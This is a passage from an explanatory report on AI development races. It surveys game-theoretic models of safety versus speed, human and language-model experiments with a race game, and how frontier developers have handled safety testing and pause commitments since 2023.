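Stafford and colleagues model two forward-looking states, each with technical knowledge at level 1, 2 or 3. In every period, a state's knowledge has a fixed chance of rising by one level, and the state can either wait or deploy the technology. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win, but also the most likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. Victory is worth 0, defeat is worth −e, and a disaster is worth −1 to both states. These payoffs are the 2013 scale shifted down by one.

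As a hypothetical example, suppose the leader is certain to win next period, so a laggard that waits has an expected payoff of −e. If the laggard gambles by deploying its current technology, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses. Its expected payoff is then −0.2 − 0.5e, which is better than −e if enmity is above 0.4. With weaker technology that gave it only a 5 per cent chance of winning and the same risk of disaster, it would gamble only if enmity were above 0.8.

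A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the risk falls when the laggard catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is very weak, the laggard stays out of the race, and the risk rises when it catches up, as in the 2013 model. Stafford and colleagues compare the dangerous laggard to a runner who is close enough to win by cutting a corner but not by running fairly.

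They also find that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. If deploying the most powerful available version carries a risk above about 20 per cent, both states can hold back until one masters the technology or the laggard catches up. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to deploy their most powerful version at once. Applying the model's rules to these figures gives an overall disaster risk of about 4 per cent when each such deployment carries a 22 per cent risk, and about 17 per cent when it carries a 16 per cent risk. Below the 17 per cent threshold, further safety improvements lower the overall risk, because the states are already as reckless as they can be.

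Modeling Cooperation found that competition could cancel the benefit of cheaper safety. In Stafford and colleagues' model, competition can reverse that benefit, so that safety improvements make the race more dangerous. This is most likely when enmity is low, because bitter rivals are already reckless and safety improvements start to help them sooner. The model assumes that states settle on the safest equilibrium available, which real states might not manage to do.

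### Trading knowledge for restraint

In separate work from 2022, Stafford and Trager consider a bargain in which the leader shares its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to race. Without such a bargain, at enmity 0.6, the laggard with a 30 per cent chance of winning expects −0.5 from gambling and −0.6 from waiting, so it gambles. If the leader's shared discoveries reduce the laggard's loss from defeat to 0.45, the laggard does better by staying out.

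The agreement holds only if the leader can withdraw the benefit and the discoveries are of little help in the race. If the laggard could keep the benefit after a failed gamble, gambling would be worth −0.425 and the laggard would break the agreement. If the discoveries raised the laggard's chance of winning to 45 per cent at the same risk of disaster, gambling would be worth −0.41 even if the laggard lost the benefit after a failed attempt.

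In this model, sharing knowledge lowers the risk, whereas Bostrom feared that general publication would raise it. The leader chooses what to share and gets a promise in return, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers peaceful nuclear technology in return for restraint. A developer that has published its algorithms to everyone, however, cannot withhold them from a rival that races anyway.

### Does a shared disaster deter anyone?

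*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the size of a possible disaster has no effect on when rivals deploy. Two states can each pay I to deploy an AI that is worth V to whoever deploys first. The AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise both states lose D. If the winner takes everything, the leader can expect sV − (1 − s)D − I and the follower −(1 − s)D. Both expressions include the same expected loss from disaster, so that loss doesn't affect a state's choice between leading and following. The state deploys once V exceeds I/s. However, it gains relative to a world in which nobody deploys only if V exceeds [I + (1 − s)D]/s. The paper calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

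For example, if I = 1, s = 0.8 and D = 10, the region runs from V = 1.25 to V = 3.75. At V = 2, a state can expect −1.4 from deploying and −2 from letting its rival deploy, so it deploys first, even though both states would get 0 if neither deployed. Doubling D raises the upper boundary to 6.25 and leaves the lower one unchanged. A worse disaster therefore widens the range in which states race at an expected loss. The paper's formal statement of this result subtracts the boundaries in the wrong order, but the conclusion still follows.

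The cancellation requires two assumptions. A state must lose as much from its rival's disaster as from its own, and a state that waits must be certain that its rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI. Let D′ be the loss from a rival's disaster and q the chance that the rival deploys if this state waits. The state then deploys when V exceeds

[I + (1 − s)(D − qD′)]/s.

With I = 1 and s = 0.8, the threshold is:

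| Assumption | D = 10 | D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival certain to deploy, equal losses | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Rival certain to deploy, its disaster costs this state half as much | 2.50 | 3.75 |
| Rival has an even chance of deploying, equal losses | 2.50 | 3.75 |
| Rival will not deploy | 3.75 | 6.25 |

The size of the disaster matters in every row except the first. The assumption of equal losses is plausible for human extinction but less so for a failure that mainly damages the country that caused it. The assumption that the rival is certain to accelerate is harder to defend. The paper justifies it on the grounds that the race is already under way, which makes a rival's acceleration the default. But at V = 2, a state that expects its rival to wait will also wait, since deploying would bring −1.4 instead of 0. Both the race and mutual restraint are then self-fulfilling, and the suicide region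 describes only the race.

A state's threshold also depends on how safe it thinks its rival's AI would be. In the example with D = 10, if the state thinks that AI would be safe with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, its threshold falls from 1.25 to 0. The paper calls this extra motive a "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the feared disaster. The paper doesn't discuss the opposite case, but by the same formula, the threshold rises to 2.5 if the state thinks the probability is 0.9.

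One proposed remedy is for developers to post money in advance that they would forfeit if they deployed unsafely. The paper puts the required liability at 2D, the amount needed to make a developer count both states' losses, but D is enough to eliminate the suicide region as the paper defines it. The alternative is to share the prize, and in the example the follower would have to receive 40 per cent of it.

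The paper also predicts that a smaller AI accident would not slow the race, because it would only make states expect a larger D. This prediction fails if the rival might wait. An accident could then make each state more cautious and perhaps more confident that the other would hold back.

### Stopping when a rival is watching

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same speed, and each can respond when the other stops. A firm that stops can't start again. The danger depends on how advanced the leading technology is, and it ends once both firms have stopped.

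Suppose that a firm's profits rise at rate α when it advances and fall at rate β when its rival does, and that the hazard λ, the rate at which disaster may strike, rises as the technology advances. A firm whose rival has stopped will continue until λ reaches α. Once λ has reached α, either firm can therefore stop, knowing that the other will see this and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh work backwards from that point to show that neither firm goes any further.

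The firms still go too far. If they chose together, they would account for the damage that each firm's advance does to the other's profits, and they would stop when λ reached α − β. In one of the paper's examples, where α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, competition takes them to twice that hazard.

This limit depends on each firm seeing at once that the other has stopped. If the news takes time, the firm that stops loses ground while the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh examine a case in which λ stays at 1, so a disaster would strike after one period on average if the firms kept going. With a discount rate of 0.1, racing forever becomes an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 periods on average. Each firm knows that the other is rational, and continuing to race is so dangerous that even slow news is enough to make them stop.

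They then allow for a rival that will never stop, whatever happens. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational. The results depend on the average delay:

| Average delay in the news | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 periods | They may stop together at once, or race forever |
| Between 0.6 and 2.3 periods | They race until disaster strikes |
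| Less than 0.6 periods | Stopping first becomes worthwhile |

When news is slow, a firm gains little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. With faster news, a firm loses less by waiting, so each wants the other to go first and neither stops. With still faster news, a firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow quickly. As monitoring improves, restraint therefore disappears and then returns. With these figures, the harmful middle stage, in which neither firm stops, disappears once each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational above about 12 per cent.

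Firms in this example stop racing at such low levels of trust only because racing leads to disaster so quickly. If the danger were smaller, they would need more trust before they stopped. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how much real companies would need to trust each other, but the reason partial monitoring can backfire doesn't depend on them.

A more important assumption is that stopping ends the danger. If existing AI systems remained dangerous, a firm would have to compare the benefit of advancing with the extra danger it would add. Fudenberg and Koh show that it would stop when α was no greater than the growth in λ divided by r + λ, where λ is the hazard and r is the discount rate. With α = 0.5, r = 0.1 and λ growing by 0.2 per period, the firm stops if λ is 0.2 but continues if λ is 0.5. A firm that already expects disaster soon has less to lose by going on, so greater danger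 can prolong the race.

### Pacing instead of stopping

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a second paper by the same economists, lets firms slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is a hazard only while the leading AI is ahead of safety research, so it continues during a pause until safety research catches up. Two firms that moved together at speed g could therefore advance forever without risk. This is a form of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance.

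Assume for simplicity that the hazard is a constant λ whenever AI is ahead of safety. Racing instead of pacing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of each firm's profits, so both firms prefer pacing if λ exceeds this amount. But if the rival never slows down, the leader can avoid the danger only until the rival catches up, and it loses part of its lead by slowing down. A temporary slowdown is then worthwhile only if λ exceeds (1 − g)α.

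With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, firms can't sustain pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, they may pace or race, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, always racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, to 0.1 and 0.2 at g = 0.9, because firms give up less growth by keeping to its speed.

In one example from the middle range, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, finds that the rival won't cooperate, and resumes racing. It ends up with about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start. In theory, this small loss is enough to rule out slowing down, but a leader who saw even a modest chance of cooperation might accept it.

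Secrecy makes pacing harder. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so the paper also considers a case in which a firm's capabilities become visible to its rival only after a fixed lag. During that time, a firm can race unnoticed and build a lead that it keeps after the rival finds out. For the same values of α, β and g, with a discount rate of 3, the paper's condition gives these limits:

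| Hazard when AI is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

One unit of time is how long a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability. Firms can tolerate more secrecy when the danger is greater, because a secret lead is worth less if disaster is likely to follow. Transparency changes the outcome only in the middle range. The paper suggests that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, track their unreleased models.

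All of this assumes that safety research continues at the same speed when AI development slows. If safety researchers need the newest models, pacing would also slow safety research and bring less benefit.

### How much speed competition adds

In Gan's model of an 18-month race, three laboratories go from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to research that makes AI more capable, and keeps that share throughout.

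For each laboratory, Gan calculates a hurdle: how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before the laboratory will accept it. With N laboratories, a monthly discount rate r, a contest sensitivity κ and a prize worth a share w of the industry's final value, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)w.

A common rule that maximised the laboratories' joint payoff would set the hurdle at r, or 0.25 per cent a month. A racing laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds, which raises the hurdle to 0.75 per cent. The risk of losing the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points, bringing it to about 8.3 per cent.

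Gan chose κ so that racing laboratories would devote half their computing power to research, as the baseline assumes. The model therefore shows how much they would have to care about finishing first for racing at that speed to be rational, but it doesn't predict the speed itself. At the fitted value of κ, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

The two reasons for haste reinforce each other, because a laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private benefit of speed, including its better odds of winning. Without the contest, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 12 per cent. If the contest remains but each laboratory counts all the danger from its own research, the chance falls to 33 per cent. The share of the risk attributed to the contest, discussed earlier, therefore depends on which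 problem is removed first.

The common rule that extends the 18-month race to 69 months reduces the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent, but it cuts the share of computing power spent on capability research to 0.06 per cent, which few companies would accept. A rule that could delay the final milestone by no more than a year would still reduce the chance to 47 per cent, achieving about 40 per cent of the full improvement.

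One laboratory acting alone achieves much less. If it adopts the 0.06 per cent share, its rivals lower theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe remains 57 per cent. Gan also uses the model to estimate the potential effect of the safety audits in the White House accord. If every laboratory raised safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, racing laboratories would respond by raising capability research to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if the same safety effort came with a common rule on speed. As in the model of Stafford and colleagues, competitors use some of the extra safety to take more risk, but here the net effect is still beneficial.

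In Gan's baseline, the race speeds up as more laboratories join. Two laboratories would spend 11 per cent of their computing power on capability research, three would spend 50 per cent, and four would spend the maximum of 95 per cent. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two laboratories to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. This calculation assumes that, at any given speed, the danger from the whole industry is the same however many laboratories there are. If each new laboratory instead adds its own danger, they may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

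In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study the division of an industry differently, using firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). With the industry's total resources fixed, dividing them among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes AGI more dangerous if it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. This result resembles the suicide region, but it arises from market structure. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI more dangerous on one side of that critical size and safer on the other. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources and a cautious public developer can help in some circumstances. Like the teams in the 2013 model,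 their firms choose only once, so none can punish a rival for speeding up.

Gan's results depend on the scenario. If a full-speed race would last less than about 13 months, or carry less than about a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe, no value of κ makes spending half of all computing power on research an equilibrium. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, but the model's figure should be higher because it assumes a full-speed race. Delay helps only because laboratories learn about safety in the meantime. If they learned nothing, a slower race would just expose the world to dangerous AI for longer, and even a common rule would not slow the race.

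### When restraint lasts

| Model | When rivals can hold back | Effect of seeing what rivals do |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | When the danger is high enough for careful habits to pay | Lets developers retaliate, with less effect in a short race |
| Stafford and colleagues | When waiting is likely to make deployment safe and the laggard has little reason to gamble | Not tested, because states always know each other's level |
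| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | When losers share the prize or unsafe developers pay a penalty | Calms the early race but may start a sprint at the end |
| Fudenberg and Koh | When each firm expects the other to notice that it has stopped, and to follow | Usually helps, but can backfire when trust is low |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | When the danger outweighs what both gain by racing | Helps when the danger is moderate |
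| Gan | When a rule on speed binds every laboratory | Not tested |

In these models, greater danger encourages restraint when holding back makes a disaster less likely, for example because a rival will also hold back or safety research will catch up. It does not restrain a state that is certain its rival will deploy anyway. In Han and colleagues' model, it encourages restraint without developers having to predict what others will do, because careless developers lose their winnings often enough that others stop copying them.

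Whether information makes a race safer depends on what it reveals. In the 2013 model, teams learn who is ahead, and a team that discovers it is slightly behind may cut its precautions. In both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, firms learn whether a rival has stopped or kept to the agreed pace, which usually makes it safer to hold back. In practice, one disclosure can reveal both. An evaluator's report that a company's unreleased model is no stronger than agreed reassures rivals, but a report that the company is about to finish could start the final sprint that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts. Monitors could reduce this problem by reporting only whether each company had stayed within an agreed limit, not how close it had come.

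## Experiments with people and AI models playing race games

Theorists assume how the players in a race model respond to one another, but experimenters can pay people to play a race and observe what they do, though the prizes are small.

### A race between strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who helped develop the evolutionary models on which the game is based. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and matched them in pairs. Each person played a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round.

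Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Unsafe moves also earned slightly more in each round. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A player who never changed its move could expect these payoffs in points:

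| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Only this player unsafe | Only the rival unsafe | Both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10 per cent, unsafe play earns more whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, a player does best by matching the rival, whether safe or unsafe, as in the earlier two-company example with low enmity. But players could also change their moves, and any lead won the whole prize. Even at 90 per cent, one unsafe move in a nine-round race against an always-safe rival carries only a 10 per cent risk and raises the expected score from 59 to 99 points. The 2013 model creates the same temptation to win by cutting safety very slightly.

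The game differs from the 2013 model mainly in that one player's setback does not hurt the other. A player therefore has no reason to care about its rival's precautions, except that a careless rival moves faster. A player can even do better by losing. At 90 per cent, a player who starts safe and then copies an always-unsafe rival finishes half a step behind, faces no setback and can expect 17 points. Playing unsafe from the start would lead to a tie and an expected score of only 7. The game also has only two players, who can always see each other's progress, so it can't test what the 2013 model predicts about extra teams or hidden capabilities.

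### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions made from the second round onwards by 338 people in 172 pairs. Participants chose unsafe development 58 per cent of the time.

The researchers had registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but the rate of unsafe play was 56 per cent in both groups. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to affect how they played. To measure this attitude, they had each participant choose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice did not predict how often that person played unsafe.

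The payoffs may partly explain the first result. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent makes unsafe play much worse, but it doesn't change which of the two constant strategies is better against a safe or an unsafe rival. Lowering it to 10 per cent does. The researchers added the 10 per cent treatment after people did not behave as their model predicted, and the rate of unsafe play was higher, at 64 per cent. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but the three treatments were run at different times and with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group and 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

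After the main predictions failed, the researchers chose exploratory analyses, which found that people were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In a regression that treats each influence separately, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplies the odds of an unsafe reply by 2.4 (coefficient 0.863). In the fullest regression, it multiplies the odds by 1.8 for a player who had just played safe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). The registered analysis, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, gives a smaller coefficient of 0.282, which just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

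The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest regression, each step ahead lowers the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), but only if both players have just played safe. Leaving out the player's first move changes the coefficient to −0.238, which is not significant (p = 0.113). Adding up the terms of the fullest regression gives a different effect for each possible previous round:

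| Previous round | Coefficient for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.30 |
| Player safe, opponent unsafe | −0.08 |
| Player unsafe, opponent safe | +0.17 |
| Both unsafe | +0.21 |

A negative number means that leaders were more careful than laggards. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimates have the opposite sign, and unsafe moves were more common than safe ones. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their regressions show associations, not causes.

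They also built an evolutionary model of the game with four simple strategies. At its main setting, the model predicts unsafe play 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time at the three levels of risk, but people chose it 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time. The model comes close to the data only when its players learn very little from success and often switch strategy at random. It is therefore a possible explanation of the behaviour, but it provides little independent evidence for that explanation.

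### Patent races with assigned positions

The effect of position is hard to measure in this game because players' own choices determine their positions. Someone inclined to play unsafe gets ahead by doing so and then probably continues. This could hide a tendency for people to take more risks when they are behind. Experimenters can avoid the problem by deciding who starts ahead.

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, ran a laboratory race without a safety choice. They held eight sessions, and each participant played ten races against randomly chosen, anonymous opponents. In every round, players chose to do no research, a little, or a lot, which cost more than three times as much as a little. The first player to reach a target level of knowledge won a prize. In theory, tied players should both invest as much as they can, but once one falls at least two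 points behind, that player should give up and the leader should slow down.

People broadly followed this pattern. Tied players invested most, leaders less and followers least, and players wasted more money in races that began with a tie. This supports the idea that close races are more intense. Kassab and Xie also describe a 2018 experiment by Aghion and colleagues, in which stronger competition made close rivals invest more and laggards invest less. But in Zizzo's earlier *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and a widening gap did not lead to the near-monopoly that theory predicted.

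Followers in a patent race have to pay for every step of catching up, while the online AI race offered them a shortcut that also earned more in the short run. It would therefore be consistent for people to give up in the patent race and gamble in the AI race. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a laggard gives up or gambles depending on how far behind it is. An experiment could test this directly by assigning leads of different sizes and offering a risky shortcut.

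Kassab and Xie included one form of shared knowledge. If both players invested in a round, each gained an extra point of knowledge from the other's work. Players who had just received such a point went on to invest more, but they may have been responding to an active rival, since the point appeared only when both had invested. The result is therefore not clear evidence that sharing discoveries intensifies a race, which would contradict Gan's argument about full openness. The game also differs from Gan's ideal case, in which every laboratory receives every discovery, because the rival received only part of the benefit and only if it was investing too.

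Silipo's 2005 experiment, which Kassab and Xie also summarise, let players choose whether to research together. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started at different positions, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. This is discouraging for agreements on pacing, which would have to last through the final stage. However, Silipo's players risked only losing a prize, and a shared danger would have given them another reason to keep cooperating.

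### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI language models play the two-player game against copies of themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han were part of the team, which compared 60 sequences of moves from each model with 340 from the human experiment. The title calls these frontier models, but most are smaller, cheaper versions of their developers' best systems. The team also fitted a statistical model to each group's moves to find what best predicted an unsafe choice:

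| Player | Unsafe moves, rounds 1–5 | Best predictor of an unsafe move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Position in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Opponent's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Risk level |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None clear |
| People | 56% | Opponent's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Risk level |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Opponent's last move |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Risk level |

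GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as the human average, but the model hardly responded to its opponent. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time at a maximum risk of 10 per cent and almost never at 90 per cent, which is a sensible response to the payoffs but unlike what people did. People also differed from one another far more than repeated runs of one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted all the sequences into eleven common patterns and found human games in every pattern, while all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two.

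The models were very sensitive to their instructions. In a separate test, the team added a sentence to the prompt describing the company executive's attitude to risk. Changing that description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. When the team measured people's attitudes to risk, these made almost no difference to how they played. A researcher who simulates a race with language models could therefore get nearly any result by describing the executives differently.

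It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Human participants had to pass a comprehension test before playing. The main comprehension check in Pham and colleagues' study covered only Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 per cent of those about expected payoffs. Larger models may do much better, but recalling the rules correctly would not be enough to show that they understood the game.

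The team also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano:

| Model | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. This is weak evidence against the 2013 result on extra teams, because adding players also changed the payoffs in each round, and the danger was still private. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, playing unsafe 33 per cent of the time in last place and 20 per cent in the lead. When prompts described a bold executive, the pattern reversed, with unsafe play 50 per cent of the time in last place and 63 per cent in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect that this happened because reckless players had already moved into the lead, a problem that also affects the human data.

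### Role-playing exercises

Role-playing games capture more of the real situation, because players can negotiate, break promises and respond to crises. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experiences of people who ran 43 sessions over four years of Intelligence Rising, a game about possible AI futures. Its findings include the destabilising effects of AI races.

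The experiences of people who ran the games can suggest how a race might go wrong, but they don't show how much of the outcome was due to competition and how much to the scenario and the players. A simulated catastrophe does players no real harm, and many of them may have wanted to see what the next technology would do. Other exercises are mainly for teaching. In December 2024 the Dutch university HvA ran Age of Intelligence, a three-hour game in which thirty students and staff formed five teams representing major powers and technology companies.

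### From players to boards and governments

The rates of unsafe play in the experiment can't be used to predict how often a company would cut its safety work. The online participants had two minutes for each move, could not communicate and were playing for £2. A company board has months to decide, has advisers, lawyers and shareholders, and can talk to its rivals or to a regulator. Some of these differences would probably make a board more careful, but pressure from investors could make it less careful.

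The tendency to answer recklessness with recklessness is more likely to carry over. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that people also commonly copy their opponent's last move in repeated games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The habit therefore probably doesn't depend on the details of the race game. If executives share it, one company's visible shortcut could lead others to take shortcuts even where the formal payoffs would allow restraint, and visible restraint could spread too. The finding about falling behind needs a new experiment with assigned positions before anyone relies on it for policy.

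The online game differs most from a race between governments in that each player risked only their own earnings. A state that races towards a dangerous technology endangers its own citizens and everyone else's. People might take more care if their choices could ruin others, or less if others would bear part of the harm. A laboratory experiment with students could help to show which, if one player's setback wiped out both players' earnings.

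Language models are poor substitutes for either group, because a sentence in the prompt can change their behaviour more than any feature of the race does. Tests on them would be more directly useful if companies or governments began to delegate decisions about the race to AI systems. Researchers would then need to test the specific system being used, with the same instructions and information.

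## How AI developers have treated safety under competition since 2023

### How close the leaders are

The race models describe a contest using a few quantities, including the number of teams, the distance between them and how much each would lose if a rival won. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a survey that found 72 projects working towards artificial general intelligence in 2020, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. In late 2026, only a handful of developers are near the front. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best open-weight models are some months behind.

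Some rich companies trail the leaders. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on its Intelligence Index and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44. Meta also has a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, and the leading companies have unreleased models, so public scores show the gaps between companies only roughly.

Even an exact score would not show how dangerous the race is, because the 2013 model measures a lead against the delay that full precautions would cause, and nobody knows how long that delay would be for today's systems. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If full precautions take six months, its lead is 0.5, and by the formula s = Δ/e it takes full precautions if enmity is 0.5 or lower. If full precautions take two years, the same three months are a lead of only 0.125, and at enmity 0.5 the leader's safety level falls to 0.25.

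Teams in the 2013 model also have fixed capabilities, whereas a real leader might use its AI to speed up its own research and so pull further ahead. The best evidence on this comes from one company, Anthropic. A small team from METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research there, using internal performance data, computing power, staffing, employee surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace, and AI assistance tentatively accounted for 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from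 tasks with clear answers, which may not represent research as a whole.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's figures to estimate the effect of AI alone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put it at 1.7 times the historical pace, or about four-fifths of a doubling if the factors multiply (2^0.8 = 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, such a speed-up had less than a 4 per cent chance of arriving by November 2026. They now all expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, some company will probably have AI in 2027 that could replace its entire human research staff.

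Whether a lead compounds depends on how soon rivals get the same help. If a rival starts three months behind and never gets the speed-up, after a year the leader has made progress that would have taken more than 20 months at the old pace, while the rival has made 12 months' worth. The gap grows from 3 months to about 11. If the rival gets the same speed-up three months after the leader, it still reaches each level three months late, but the leader now makes about five months of progress at the old pace in that time, so the gap in capability still grows. METR examined only Anthropic, so its estimate can't show which case is closer to the truth.

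A growing gap of the second kind would not make the race safer by itself. In the model, only the ratio between the lead and the progress given up for precautions matters, and if precautions take a fixed amount of time, both grow at the same rate. Six weeks of testing once meant giving up six weeks of progress, but at 1.7 times the pace it means giving up about ten weeks of progress at the earlier pace. Developers would gain some safety only if AI also shortened the testing.

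### A shared market, so far

Unlike the teams in the 2013 model, AI companies have so far shared a market, and it is growing very fast. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold. At those rates, Anthropic would catch up from a third of OpenAI's revenue in about a year, so a company's lead in the market has not been secure from one year to the next.

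A shared market should lower enmity, but developers may not be competing for revenue. If the first company to automate its research then left its rivals behind, companies would stop sharing the market at the point the race models describe. Enmity also differs between pairs of rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and gives this as one reason not to stop development. The same essay describes other AI companies as firms that Anthropic can influence by example. On the model's scale, enmity is high towards authoritarian states and much lower towards other AI companies.

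### Shorter tests

Cuts in testing time are the most direct sign of skimping on safety that outsiders can hope to find, and the clearest reports concern OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had already set. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. Testers had about six months for GPT-4, released in March 2023. People who knew about the tests blamed competition, while OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

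Both explanations can be true. An automated test can do in an hour what took a person a week, so shorter testing is not necessarily worse. Searching for dangers that nobody has thought of is harder to automate, and one tester of GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Less time for that search probably does reduce safety.

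Anthropic has described a milder version of the same pressure. In its log of policy changes (Anthropic 2026), it records finishing one round of evaluations in 2024 three days after its own three-month deadline because staff wanted to measure the model's abilities better. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", where elicitation means drawing out a model's full abilities. This gave testers more time for each round and the company more time between rounds. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If AI progress became twice as fast, a six-month interval would cover as much progress as a year did before.

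### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quotes the central commitment, that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. Apart from an exception in the small print, the promise didn't depend on what rivals did.

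Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how that exception grew:

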